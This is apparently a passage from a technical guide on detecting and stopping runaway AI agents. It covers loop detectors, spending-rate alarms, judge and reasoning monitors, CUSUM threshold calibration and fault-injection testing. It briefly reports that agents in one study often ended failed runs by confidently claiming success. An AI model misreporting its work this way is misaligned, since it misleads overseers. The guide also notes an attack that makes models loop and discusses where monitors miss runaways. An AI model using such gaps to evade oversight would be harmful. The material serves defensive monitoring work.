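| 3 | Add the line | Done | B |
| 4 | Run the tests | Test 2 fails | B |
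| 5 | Delete the line | Done | A |
| 6 | Run the tests | Test 1 fails | A |
| 7 | Add the line | Done | B |
| 8 | Run the tests | Test 2 fails | B |
| 9 | Delete the line | Done | A |
| 10 | Run the tests | Test 1 fails | A |

This alarm trips when three of the last 20 calls are identical. The agent requests a test run at steps 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm trips at step 6, before the tests run a third time.

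This alarm trips when **three of the last 20 calls are identical and have identical results**. By step 6, the test run has failed on test 1 twice and on test 2 once. The third failure on test 1 trips the alarm at step 10. Neither edit has occurred three times by then.

The **short-cycle check** trips an alarm when two consecutive blocks of up to five calls match. Steps 2 to 5 are test, add, test, delete, and steps 6 to 9 are the same, so the alarm trips at step 9 with a block length of *p* = 4. No shorter block matches earlier, because the two edits, add and delete, differ.

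**Outside state, *k* = 5.** Every stretch of five steps contains an edit, so the file keeps changing and the alarm never trips. If the rule counts only versions that the run has not produced before, the last change that counts is version B at step 3. Steps 4 to 8 produce no new version, so the alarm trips at step 8.

The first detector is the quickest here, but it would trip just as quickly on a run that is going well. Suppose the agent makes a different edit each time and each edit fixes one more test. The agent still runs the tests at steps 2, 4 and 6, so the first detector still trips at step 6, while the others do not trip.

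Small differences between results can also keep the second detector from triggering. Many test programs print how long they took, so two failures on the same test may differ by a hundredth of a second and produce different hashes. The software should remove times, dates and request numbers from results before comparing them.

### Watching the rate of spending

A spending-rate detector adds up the charges for all calls in the last *w* minutes, divides by *w*, and trips if the result is above a threshold. It doesn't depend on calls repeating, so it can catch fan-out and growing contexts that the call-based detectors miss.

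A spending-rate threshold needs up-to-date cost figures. After each model call, OpenDev calculates the cost from the provider's token count and a price list, and adds it to a running total. If the accounting agent's paid calls had been tracked in a similar way, a threshold of $10 a minute would have caught it within about a second, since it was spending more than $13 a second.

The length of the window determines which runaways it catches. On its worst days, Albergotti's coding agent cost about $100, an average of 7 cents a minute, which would look harmless in a one-minute window. Also tracking the total over 24 hours would have revealed the high spending.

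Because the context grows, each step costs more as a run goes on, even in a healthy run, so a fixed threshold per step tends to trigger on long runs whether or not they are stuck. Comparing each step's cost with that of the same step number in past runs helps, but this still misses an agent that reads useless articles at an ordinary pace, because its spending is normal.

### Having a second model read the run

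A second model, or *judge*, can look for work that is varied but unproductive. Every few steps, the software gives it the task and the log and prompts it to assess what the latest steps have added. It might flag that the last thirty articles the research agent read support an answer the agent already had.

If the judge reads the whole log every ten steps in the 50-step run from the token calculation, it takes in 340,000 tokens, about 12% on top of the agent's own 2.95 million. Reading the log after every step would roughly double the total number of tokens read. A cheaper model or a summary of the log lowers the cost, but the summary may omit the repetition that the judge should find. With a check only every ten steps, a runaway can also continue for nearly ten steps before the next check.

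### Loops inside a single model call

A model can also get stuck in a loop while reasoning, before it requests any tool. Detectors that compare tool calls then have no calls to check, and a cost meter that updates after each model call doesn't show the spending until that call ends.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor for such cases. (The earlier survey of agent operations is by a different Wang.) A second model reads the first model's reasoning as it appears, one passage at a time, with blank lines separating the passages. Using the original question and all the earlier reasoning as context, it checks each passage for nine kinds of error, including reasoning loops, and returns a verdict. If it finds an error, the software interrupts the first model.

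In the most striking test, the monitor cut a run from more than 428 seconds to less than 4. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, under an attack called Deadlock, which uses specially crafted numerical inputs to make a model repeat itself. The tests of attacks that waste computing time used 100 common-sense questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the monitor.

Under attack, the model used about 34 times as many tokens as it normally needs for such questions without the monitor, and about a ninth of the normal amount with it. The monitor therefore stopped the model well before it could have answered, which saved the owner money but left the user without an answer. Another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, was harder to stop. Under the same attack, it used 16.9 times its normal number of tokens without the monitor and 4.7 times with it.

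In a separate test on mathematics problems, a different monitor, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, raised false alarms on only two of 193 correct chains of reasoning (1.04%). No single set-up has therefore shown both the speed and the low false-alarm rate. Almost all the loops also came from attacks. Loops and other failures to manage the reasoning made up at most 1.7% of the errors in ordinary wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems, so the study provides little evidence about loops that arise by accident.

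How well a monitor detects loops can depend heavily on its instructions. Gemini 3 Flash found the start of 94% of reasoning loops when given the list of nine errors, but only 2% without it. For GPT-4o, the list made hardly any difference (62% with it, 60% without).

The monitor lengthened one run from 41.92 to 50.06 seconds. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell into a loop without writing a blank line, so the monitor received the whole loop as one long passage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting the text after a fixed number of tokens instead of at blank lines.

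They also acknowledge that the monitor uses a lot of computing power. It rereads all the earlier passages each time it checks a new one, so if a model writes 200 passages of 100 tokens each, the monitor reads about 2 million tokens to check 20,000. Caching would reduce the computation, and so would a simpler first check. In one of the team's examples, the model wrote almost nothing except "wait", "but" and "hold on". A short program that counts repeated phrases could have caught this repetition without a second model.

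### What each detector needs and costs

| Detector | What it has to observe | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Tool names and arguments | One hash and one count per call |
| Identical calls and results | The same, plus results without times and other changing details | Slightly more, and the last repeat has already run |
| Short cycles | The order of recent calls | At most 15 comparisons per call for cycles of up to five |
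| Outside state | Files, records or test results that the task should change | Milliseconds to hash a file, possibly minutes to run a test suite, and new code for each kind of task |
| Rate of spending | The time and price of every call | One addition per call, and a price list to maintain |
| Judge of the whole run | The task and the full log | About 12% more reading in the example, if it checks every ten steps |
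| Reasoning monitor | The reasoning as the model writes it, and a way to interrupt | One model call per passage, each longer than the last |

The first three take little enough compute to run on every agent. The last may not be available at all, because a provider that returns only a finished answer or a summary leaves the monitor with nothing to read in time.

### When repetition is the job

False alarms come mainly from agents that have a good reason to repeat themselves, such as checking for an email, waiting for a build or retrying a service after a brief outage.

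*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this sort of work, with 100 tasks in ten imitation web services, including email, a calendar and a stock-trading site. A typical task is to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $500. By default, each task lasts up to ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out.

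Suppose such an agent repeatedly looks at the page and sleeps for ten seconds. The identical-call alarm trips on its third look. Comparing results doesn't help, because an unchanged page gives an unchanged result. Looking and sleeping also form a short cycle, and the outside state stays the same because nothing has happened yet. All four detectors from the trace would therefore flag an agent that is doing what the user asked. If a flag ended the run, the agent would fail all 20 tasks without an event. The benchmark compares agents, not detectors, so it gives no false-alarm rate, but its tasks would be good test cases for measuring one.

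It also suggests a way to avoid many of these alarms. The team gave some agents a plain `sleep` tool and others `wait_for`, which takes a condition and a maximum waiting time. `wait_for` saves the text of the page and compares it with the current text once a second. It asks the model whether the condition is met only when something new appears. The repeated checks run in ordinary code inside one tool call, so a loop detector doesn't count them, and the maximum waiting time keeps the call from hanging.

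| GPT-5.4 with | Tasks solved | Median tool calls | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sleep` | 68 of 100 | 19.5 | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| `wait_for` | 75 of 100 | 6 | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |

When the team stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median cost rose to $4.65 with `sleep` and $0.48 with `wait_for`, and one task with `sleep` cost $31.15. The agents often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. An alarm on such a run would be false in that the agent was working on its task, but it would correctly identify wasted money. The remedy is a better way of waiting, because ending the run would lose the task as well as the money already spent.

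Weaker models gained less from the new tool. GPT-4o solved 48 tasks with `wait_for` and 46 with `sleep`, while the small model Qwen 3.5 9B solved 48 with `wait_for` and 49 with `sleep`. Both models cost about half as much to run with `wait_for`.

Retries need a different treatment, because sensible retries differ from a retry storm in their timing. Suppose a service is down for a minute, and an agent calls it at 0, 5, 15, 35 and 75 seconds. The fifth call succeeds, but an alarm set at three identical calls trips at 15 seconds. An agent in a retry storm might make the same five calls within one second. A detector that also records when calls are made can allow the spaced retries and flag the burst.

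For builds and other long jobs, a detector that compares results can tell a hung job from a healthy one only if the status tool reports progress. A message such as "240 of 600 files compiled" changes as the build advances and stops changing when it hangs. A message such as "running for 310 seconds" is new every time, so the detector would miss a hang. If the tool returns only "running", healthy and hung builds look the same, and only a limit on the total waiting time can end the wait.

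## Setting an alarm threshold

Every detector needs a threshold. A low one catches more runaways sooner but also flags more healthy runs. Because runaways are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector flags only a small fraction of healthy runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 runs a month, 10 of which are runaways. Its detector catches 90% of runaways and wrongly flags 5% of normal runs. It flags 9 runaways and about 49 of the 990 normal runs, so only 9 of its roughly 58 alarms are real.

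In general, if a share *r* of all runs are runaways, and the detector flags a share *d* of the runaways and a share *f* of the normal runs, the share of alarms that are real is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

| Change to the example | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 15% |
| The detector catches every runaway | 59 | 17% |
| It misfires on 1% of normal runs instead of 5% | 19 | 48% |
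| 10% of runs are runaways | 135 | 67% |
| 0.1% of runs are runaways | 51 | 2% |

Catching every runaway barely raises the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% triples it. The last two rows show why a detector that works well in a test with many runaways can do poorly in ordinary use.

Few owners know *r*. They can estimate it by reading a random sample of runs, including runs that set off no alarm, but the sample has to be large. A sample of 100 runs from this company would have a more than one-in-three chance of containing no runaways.

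### How checks at every step add up

The 5% in the example applies to a whole run, but most detectors check after every step. If a detector misfires on 0.1% of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 100 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

If a detector misfires on 0.1% of steps, and each misfire is independent of the others, about 9.5% of 100-step runs will have a false alarm. To keep that share at 5%, the detector may misfire on only about 0.05% of steps. Misfires on real runs tend to cluster, because whatever sets off the alarm at one step is often still there at the next. The same number of misfires then falls in fewer runs, so the share of runs with a false alarm is usually lower than 9.5%. It can't exceed 10%, since 100 chances of 0.1% add up to 10%.

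People who monitor AI systems often overlook that repeated comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common statistical check that repeatedly compares recent scores with earlier ones without correcting for the number of comparisons. When nothing had changed, the check still raised a false alarm on 75% of the score streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

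The remedy is to count false alarms per run instead of per step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest value the signal reaches in each successful run and sets the threshold from those maxima. The number of steps then no longer matters, because a run raises a false alarm only if its maximum is above the threshold.

The method resembles the rank rule for ceilings but makes a stronger promise. Instead of holding the error rate at *α* only on average, it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below *α* for a share 1 − *δ* of all the calibration samples an owner might collect. It needs at least

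*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

successful runs, rounded up. With *α* and *δ* both at 5%, that is 59 runs, compared with 19 for the rank rule. The threshold is then the highest of the 59 maxima. It is too low only if all 59 runs stay below the level that 5% of successful runs exceed, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An *α* of 1% needs 299 runs.

In one of the team's tests, a judge model estimated an agent's chance of success after each tool call, and an alarm tripped if the estimate fell below 40%. This rule flagged 60% of the runs that went on to succeed, although the threshold might seem to limit that share to 40%. The team's method, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, flagged 31% of the successful runs. It caught 78% of the unsuccessful runs, while the simple rule caught 84%. A 40% false-alarm rate would be far too high for most owners, but at any level it is easy to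 mistake the alarm threshold for a limit on false alarms.

### Adding up weak evidence

One slightly suspicious step means little, while a dozen in a row may mean a lot. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such evidence as it comes in. After each step, it updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)).

Here *p*₀ is the probability of the latest observation in a healthy run, and *p*₁ is its probability in a runaway. The logarithm is positive if the observation is more likely in a runaway than in a healthy run, and negative if it is less likely. The total *S*ₜ can't fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't offset the evidence of a later runaway. The alarm trips when *S*ₜ reaches the threshold *h*.

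In this invented example, the software records whether each step produced anything new. In healthy runs, 26% of steps produce nothing new, compared with 74% in runaways. Each step that produces nothing new therefore adds ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 to the total, and any other step subtracts the same amount. The threshold is 6.9, and the agent gets stuck at step 7.

| Steps | Result | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
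| 1 | Something new | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing new | 1.05 |
| 3–4 | Something new | 0 |
| 5 | Nothing new | 1.05 |
| 6 | Something new | 0 |
| 7–8 | Nothing new | 2.09 |
| 9 | Something new | 1.05 |
| 10–13 | Nothing new | 5.23 |
| 14 | Something new | 4.18 |
| 15–17 | Nothing new | 7.32 (alarm) |

The detection delay is 11 steps. An alarm that fires after five steps in a row without anything new would have missed this runaway so far, because the agent occasionally found something new.

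Two results help in choosing *h*. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that, if nothing is wrong, the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ steps. Once a runaway has started, the average delay before the alarm is roughly *h*/*I*, where *I*, called the information per step, is the average amount that a runaway's step adds to the total. In the example, *I* is 0.74 × 1.05 − 0.26 × 1.05 ≈ 0.5. With *h* = 6.9, the average time to a false alarm is at least about 1,000 steps, and the average delay is about 14 steps.

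The 1,000-step figure is only a lower bound on the average number of steps before a false alarm. In this example, the exact average is about 4,800 steps. Even a bound of 1,000 steps corresponds to a misfire rate of 0.1% per step, which could mean false alarms in up to 10% of 100-step runs.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five steps to the delay, because it raises *h* by ln 10, or 2.3. Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no other test can do much better in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews this and his other work on the subject. A better signal shortens the delay, and doubling *I* halves it.

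### Why agent runs don't fit the theory

The simplest form of the theory assumes that steps are independent, that all healthy steps follow one known pattern, and that all runaway steps follow another. Agent runs violate all three assumptions.

In the example, seven steps in a row without anything new would trip the alarm. If steps were independent, the chance of such a sequence starting at any given point in a healthy run would be about 1 in 12,000. But an agent waiting for a slow software build may produce one every time. Healthy behaviour also changes during a run, for example when a coding agent stops reading files and starts editing them. And *p*₁ depends on the kind of runaway, which nobody knows in advance.

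The delay formula also assumes that the run lasts long enough for evidence to build up. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compared an accumulating detector with one that judged each step separately, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults. The accumulating detector caught 40 percentage points more of the faults when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, but only 9 points more when three or fewer remained.

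In practice, detectors can fall far short of the formula. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) examines how quickly a detector can notice that a model has started making things up. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best type of detector caught fewer than a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Itkin attributes most of the gap to a score that captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

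CUSUM is still useful for adding up evidence, but an owner shouldn't use *e*ʰ to set the threshold. The owner can instead take the highest CUSUM total from each of a set of recorded healthy runs and apply Sadhuka and colleagues' rule to those maxima. As with ceilings, using one number per run avoids assuming that steps are independent.

An *anytime-valid* test needs no calibration runs. It treats the evidence as a series of bets against the claim that a run is healthy. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long they keep betting. The alarm can therefore trip at 1/*α*, or 20 for an *α* of 5%. But the bets are fair only if the probabilities for healthy runs are exactly right. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a version with estimated probabilities, it exceeded its target false-alarm rate on two of three datasets. *Online Safety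 Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a calibrated threshold has a slightly weaker guarantee, because it can fail with an unlucky calibration sample, but can catch considerably more unhealthy runs.

### A certified alarm for computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) combines CUSUM with a calibrated threshold. Its agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. One part checks whether a task is possible, another writes a plan, and a third carries it out in up to 100 steps. All three use qwen3.7-plus. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, and fully solved 290. The team counted the other 71 as failures, including those with partial credit.

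The monitor, also called CURA, works outside the agent and makes no language-model calls. At each step, it combines six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach";
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are;
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction;
- the number of tokens the agent wrote;
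- how the agent's time is spread over the screens it has visited;
- how new the latest screens are.

The software puts the signals on a common scale, adds them up, subtracts 0.5 and feeds the result into a CUSUM total. That result is not the likelihood ratio used in the textbook test, so the formulas *e*ʰ and *h*/*I* don't apply.

The team set the threshold using only successful runs. One group defined normal behaviour, and a separate group calibrated the alarm. Calibration starts with a high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, a statistical test checks whether the calibration runs rule out a false-alarm rate above the target. Calibration stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

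The team calls the result *certified*. With 95% confidence, the alarm will trip on no more than the target share of runs that go on to succeed. This depends on future successful runs resembling the calibration runs, with the same agent and the same mix of tasks. It also depends on the team fixing the signals and the list of thresholds before testing them on those runs. The certificate promises nothing about how many failures the alarm will catch, or whether unflagged work is correct. (*Learn then Bet* (2026) offers a method with bounds on both false alarms and missed detections.)

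| Target false-alarm rate | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Share of alarms that were real | Median steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 of 290 (2.4%) | 20 of 71 (28%) | 74% | 42 |
| 10% | 19 of 290 (6.6%) | 30 of 71 (42%) | 61% | 31 |
| 20% | 46 of 290 (15.9%) | 43 of 71 (61%) | 48% | 19 |

The team also used some of the successful runs in this table to set the thresholds. For a fairer test, it re-split the successes 200 times and measured false alarms only on runs not used for calibration. At the 10% target, the alarm flagged 5.6% of those successes on average and 41% of the failures. The false-alarm rate exceeded the target in 4.5% of the splits, in line with the 95% confidence.

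The share of real alarms is high largely because 20% of runs failed. If only 1% of runs failed and the alarm behaved the same way, the 10% setting would raise about 69 alarms per 1,000 runs, and 4 of them would be real.

With an uncertified threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, ending runs at the alarm would have saved 28.3% of the tokens the agent wrote but reduced the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

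In another experiment, the team reran 70 of the failed tasks and let a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, step in when the alarm tripped. It stepped in on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 reruns succeeded. When the team reran all 70 with the stronger model as planner, 23 also succeeded. The team estimated that about 13 successes in each set of reruns could have come from trying again, and nobody tested a supervisor that stepped in at random moments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the timing of the alarm helped.

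### How much comes from counting steps

Solved runs had a median length of 10 steps, and failed runs had a median of 23. A detector can therefore score well just by flagging long runs, whether or not the agent is doing anything odd. The alarm tends to do this because a longer run gives the total more chances to reach the threshold. At the 10% setting, it tripped with a median of 31 steps still to go, more than the whole length of a typical failed run, so it was mostly catching the very long failures.

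Kumar and colleagues tested this directly. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen solved one, where guessing would give 50%. The number of steps alone gave 70%, the number of tokens 80%, and a combination of eight signals, including both of those, 83%. The last gap could be due to chance. For alarms during a run, the combination did better:

| Alarm | Failures caught at the 5% target | At the 10% target | At the 20% target |
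|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | 28% | 42% | 61% |
| CUSUM on tokens alone | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| Step count alone | 18% (at step 74) | 34% (at step 40) | 47% (at step 26) |

At the 10% target, a rule that trips at step 40 would catch 24 of the 71 failures, while CURA catches 30. An owner could reasonably decide that catching six more failures doesn't justify a system with a vision model and six signals. At the 20% target, the gap grows to ten failures.

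A step-count alarm works only when successful runs are short. In the worked example for ceilings, where successful runs have a median of 12 steps and a long tail, an alarm at step 40 would flag 11% of them. Evaluations of a detector should therefore include a plain step counter with the same false-alarm rate for comparison. Comparing runs at the same step, or converting totals into rates, also helps account for run length. Failed runs contained about seven times as many phrases like "not working" as solved runs, but only about three times as many per model call.

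### A failed run is not necessarily a runaway

Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task. Six reached the 100-step limit, and a content filter stopped the last one. The team reviewed the six by hand and found that four were loops and two were still making varied progress. Some of the 64 had also gone in circles before declaring success, so four is the minimum number of runaways. But many failures were short and orderly. The alarm missed all five failures in the document editor and media player, because missed failures typically ended quickly with a confident, wrong claim.

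An alarm meant to stop waste should not go off for a quick wrong answer, which wastes almost nothing. A run that takes 90 steps on a 10-step job is a runaway even if it succeeds. On the same tasks, 147 runs of a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reached the step limit, and 15 of those had solved their task.

| | Task solved | Task not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable use of resources | No alarm | Failure alarm only |
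| Wasteful use of resources | Waste alarm only | Both |

CURA treats every solved run as normal, so wasteful successes raise its threshold, and each short failure it misses lowers its detection rate. The definition of an anomaly in Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations covers anything that stops a task from succeeding, so it has a similar effect. To calibrate an alarm for waste, an owner should remove wasteful successes from the set of normal runs and may add short failures to it.

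An alarm for failure can still save money, because failure and waste overlap. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, failed tasks cost $0.31 each on average and solved tasks $0.085. Failures were a fifth of the runs but nearly half the cost. But an owner who uses such an alarm to stop runaways needs to know what share of runaways it detects, which the 42% doesn't measure.

### When a threshold goes out of date

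An alarm threshold is based on healthy runs of a particular agent, and healthy runs can look different with a new model. Dubey calibrated his monitor on runs with one small model, qwen2.5:7b, and applied it to another, llama3.1:8b, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and scored 53% at ranking runs, where guessing would score 50%. Recalibrating it on llama3.1:8b raised the ranking score to 89%, so the calibration was the problem.

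Improving part of an agent can also make an existing alarm threshold unsuitable. When Kumar and colleagues replaced only the planner with a stronger model, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled, although the signals were still somewhat useful, with a ranking score of 72%.

Changes to tools also matter, because a faster tool changes the time per step and a tool that returns longer results changes the token counts. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the false-alarm rate even if the software stays the same. At the 10% setting, CURA flagged 7 of 65 successful runs that involved several applications, but none of the 20 in an image editor. A company that moved entirely to work involving several applications might therefore exceed the 10% target.

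Recalibrating doesn't always fix the problem. When Dubey made the model's choices more random, his monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even after he calibrated it on runs with the same setting. Small samples may partly explain this. He treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum for calibration, but Sadhuka and colleagues' formula shows that 15 runs are too few to support a target false-alarm rate below 18% at 95% confidence.

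Drift can also make an alarm fire too rarely. A threshold that used to flag 5% of healthy runs should still flag about 10 in every 200. If it flags 20, or none, the owner should recalibrate it.

### What to record

Resetting a threshold is quick if the records already exist. After changing models, an owner can let the alarm run without acting on it and rely on the ceiling while collecting 59 healthy runs for a 5% target.

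| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The signal's value at every step, including in runs without an alarm | Testing a different threshold on old runs |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the model's settings | Separating runs from before and after a change |
| The kind of task | Finding work on which the alarm misfires unusually often |
| The time, tokens and cost of each model call, and the arguments and result of each tool call | Computing a new signal from old runs |
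| The threshold in force and the response | Identifying runs that the alarm cut short |
| How the run ended, and a reviewer's separate verdicts on success and waste | Counting false alarms and missed runaways |

Kumar and colleagues kept a similar record of every model call, including the full reasoning, and computed the behavioural signals from it.

If an alarm ends every run it flags, the owner can't tell which of those runs would have finished, and the same is true of runs stopped by an old ceiling. To find out how often flagged runs finish, the owner can let a random one in ten continue up to the current ceiling and check how they turn out.

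An alarm based on a judge model can drift even if the agent stays the same, because a provider may update the judge. *Who Drifted* presents a method for distinguishing changes in the monitored system from changes in its judge. A simple precaution is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of old logs every week, since any change in those scores means the judge has changed.

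## Testing both defences against each kind of runaway

Normal runs are enough to set a ceiling or an alarm threshold, but not to test whether either would stop a runaway. Testers have to cause runaways on purpose, because waiting for every kind to happen takes too long. A company with ten runaways a month may see the same kind ten times and none of the other six.

### The test procedure

1. Replay recorded runs. Feed the calls, results, times and charges from old logs to the limits and detectors in their original order, and note where each would have tripped.
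2. Inject faults. Put a small program between the agent and its tools that returns errors, delays replies or withholds them, and run the agent live.
3. Add hostile content in a sandbox. Give the agent documents and tool results that someone has written to keep it busy.
4. Repeat the live tests with each defence switched on alone, with all of them on, and with only a high emergency ceiling.
5. For each kind of runaway, record the missed runaways and the money spent before the stop. Record the false stops on normal work under the same settings.

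The three results belong together because each is easy to improve at the expense of the others. For example, a ceiling of two steps ends every loop almost at once, and removing the ceiling eliminates false stops. The money total should include every charge from the start of the runaway, including charges for calls still in progress and machines the agent rented.

Replays need no model calls, so a tester can try dozens of thresholds on the same logs. But a replayed agent can't react to a warning, and a log of attacks can't show how the guards affect normal work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, therefore used both replays and live runs. They replayed 41 attacks against their guards at three settings, and the guards contained every attack. Then they ran 24 legitimate jobs live to see how many would still finish.

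For the second step, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a fault injector for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The injector can slightly change a result, replace it with a wrong one, return the wrong type of data, return an error, delay the reply, or never reply. Each fault can be permanent, occur once, or come and go. The team also ran the agents with the injector passing everything through unchanged, to check that the injector itself didn't affect the results.

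Ordinary faults can provoke most of the seven kinds. These tests are suggestions, not taken from a study.

| Kind of runaway | A way to provoke it |
|---|---|
| Exact repetition | A search tool that always returns the same empty result |
| Oscillation | Two software tests that can't both pass |
| Retry storm | A service that fails instantly, with every layer's retries switched on |
| Context growth | A tool that returns a very long, harmless log file |
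| Fan-out | A list of 1,000 items and permission to start sub-agents |
| Varied but unproductive work | A question that the available documents don't answer |
| Hung or overlong call | A tool that never replies |

The agent may handle any of these cases well, leaving no runaway to catch. A tester can reliably test a hard bound by replacing the model with a few lines of code that request a tool forever. That doesn't work for soft signals, because a real model's loops are less regular.

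The sandbox in the third step should have imitation tools, no passwords for real systems, and a small prepaid balance with automatic top-ups switched off. The containers also need a maximum lifetime, in case the defence under test fails.

Catching all twenty runaways of one kind in testing does not prove that a defence is reliable, because a defence that misses 14% of such runaways still has about a 5% chance of doing so.

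### What each defence catches

The next two tables assume that the ceilings are high enough for nearly all good runs. The repetition detector compares both calls and results, the progress check counts only states that are new to the run, and the spending-rate alarm receives each charge as soon as the provider reports it.

*Early* means soon after the runaway starts. *Late* means after the run has used all or a large part of an allowance meant for long healthy jobs. *Never* means the runaway can continue without tripping the defence. Cells marked "tested" are based on an experiment, and the others on reasoning about how the defence works.

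| Hard bounds | Step limit | Timeout | Token or money budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Late: each repeat is a step | Late: the clock keeps running | Late: each repeat uses tokens |
| Oscillation | Late: each reversal takes a step | Late: the clock keeps running | Late: each reversal uses tokens |
| Retry storm | Never, if the retries happen inside one tool call | Late: thousands of calls fit into an hour | Late: it counts only calls with a known price |
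| Context growth | Late: the last steps cost the most | Late: cost rises faster than time | Late: some runaways stay below it (tested) |
| Fan-out | Never: each sub-agent has its own count | Late: many agents can spend until then | Late, if all the sub-agents share it |
| Varied but unproductive work | Late: it caps the waste (tested) | Late: the clock keeps running | Late: it caps the waste (tested) |
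| Hung or overlong call | Never: the count doesn't rise | Late with a limit per run (tested), early with one per call | Never for a hung call, late for an overlong one |

| Soft signals | Repetition detector | Progress check | Spending-rate alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Early: calls and results match (tested) | Early: no new state appears | Never: each step has an ordinary price |
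| Oscillation | Early: the same calls and results return | Early: old states don't count | Never: each step has an ordinary price |
| Retry storm | Early, unless the retries happen inside a tool | Early, unless the retries happen inside a tool | Early: charges arrive many times a second |
| Context growth | Never: the calls differ | Never: the task may still advance | Late: the rate climbs gradually |
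| Fan-out | Never: the sub-agents' calls differ | Never: each sub-agent adds something new | Early: many charges arrive together |
| Varied but unproductive work | Never: no two calls match | Early, if the task has a measurable result | Never: the agent spends at an ordinary pace |
| Hung or overlong call | Never: there is no finished call to compare | Never, if it runs only after each step | Never: the charge comes after the call, if at all |

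Only five of the 42 cells are based on an experiment. Most of the others can be inferred almost directly from what the defence counts, but an owner should still test them, because a limit can count the right unit and still fail to cover the loop.

The tested cell for exact repetition comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues' work on loops. Ending runs when a detector flagged them as stuck saved about two steps per run and may have prevented some successes. "Early" therefore refers only to the timing of the alarm and doesn't imply a large saving.

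None of the soft signals catches context growth or a hung call early. A per-call timeout ends a hung call. To limit context growth, the software can cap the size of each tool result before adding it to the context.

### What broken tools do to agents

Iannillo and colleagues ran 1,350 test cells, in each of which one agent attempted one task under one condition. They tested every combination of two models, three agent frameworks, three conditions and 25 tasks, and ran each combination three times. The conditions were no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that caused faults.

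To choose a realistic mix of faults, the team collected problem reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without warning, and 10% were delays or hangs. Once a fault appeared, it was permanent in 91% of cases. People are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than one that fails for a second, so the team presents the mix as a stress test, not a measure of how often tools fail.

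Every run had a timeout of 3,000 seconds. Two frameworks also had a limit of 40 rounds or turns, while the LangChain agent kept LangGraph's default of 25 supersteps, which normally allows only 12 steps and a final answer. The difference between the limits was therefore larger than the difference between 40 and 25.

| Result | Injector changes nothing | Injector causes faults |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed, by framework and model | 95–100% | 88–97% |
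| Average task-completion score, out of 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |

About 30 of the 450 runs with the fault injector active did not complete. That number combines timeouts, runs that used up their steps, and crashes after a tool error, so a limit stopped at most about 7% of these runs. The evidence for the timeout cell in the table is that every run ended, although the agents' own software may have ended some of the hung calls before the timeout did.

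Bad work that finished on time was a much larger problem. The average score fell by 60%, and by 57% even among pairs in which both the run with faults and the run without them finished. Timeouts, step limits and budgets aren't meant to catch a poor answer that arrives within those limits. The result also means that a dozen test runs with broken tools may produce no runaway.

A larger model didn't help. With faults, the 120-billion-parameter model completed 91.1% of its runs, and the 20-billion-parameter model completed 95.6%. The gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think a larger model can replace a limit.

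No fault took effect in 55 of the 450 runs, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Without those runs, the score drops by 67% rather than 60%. Testers should therefore check the log to confirm that the fault took effect before they count a run as a successful defence.

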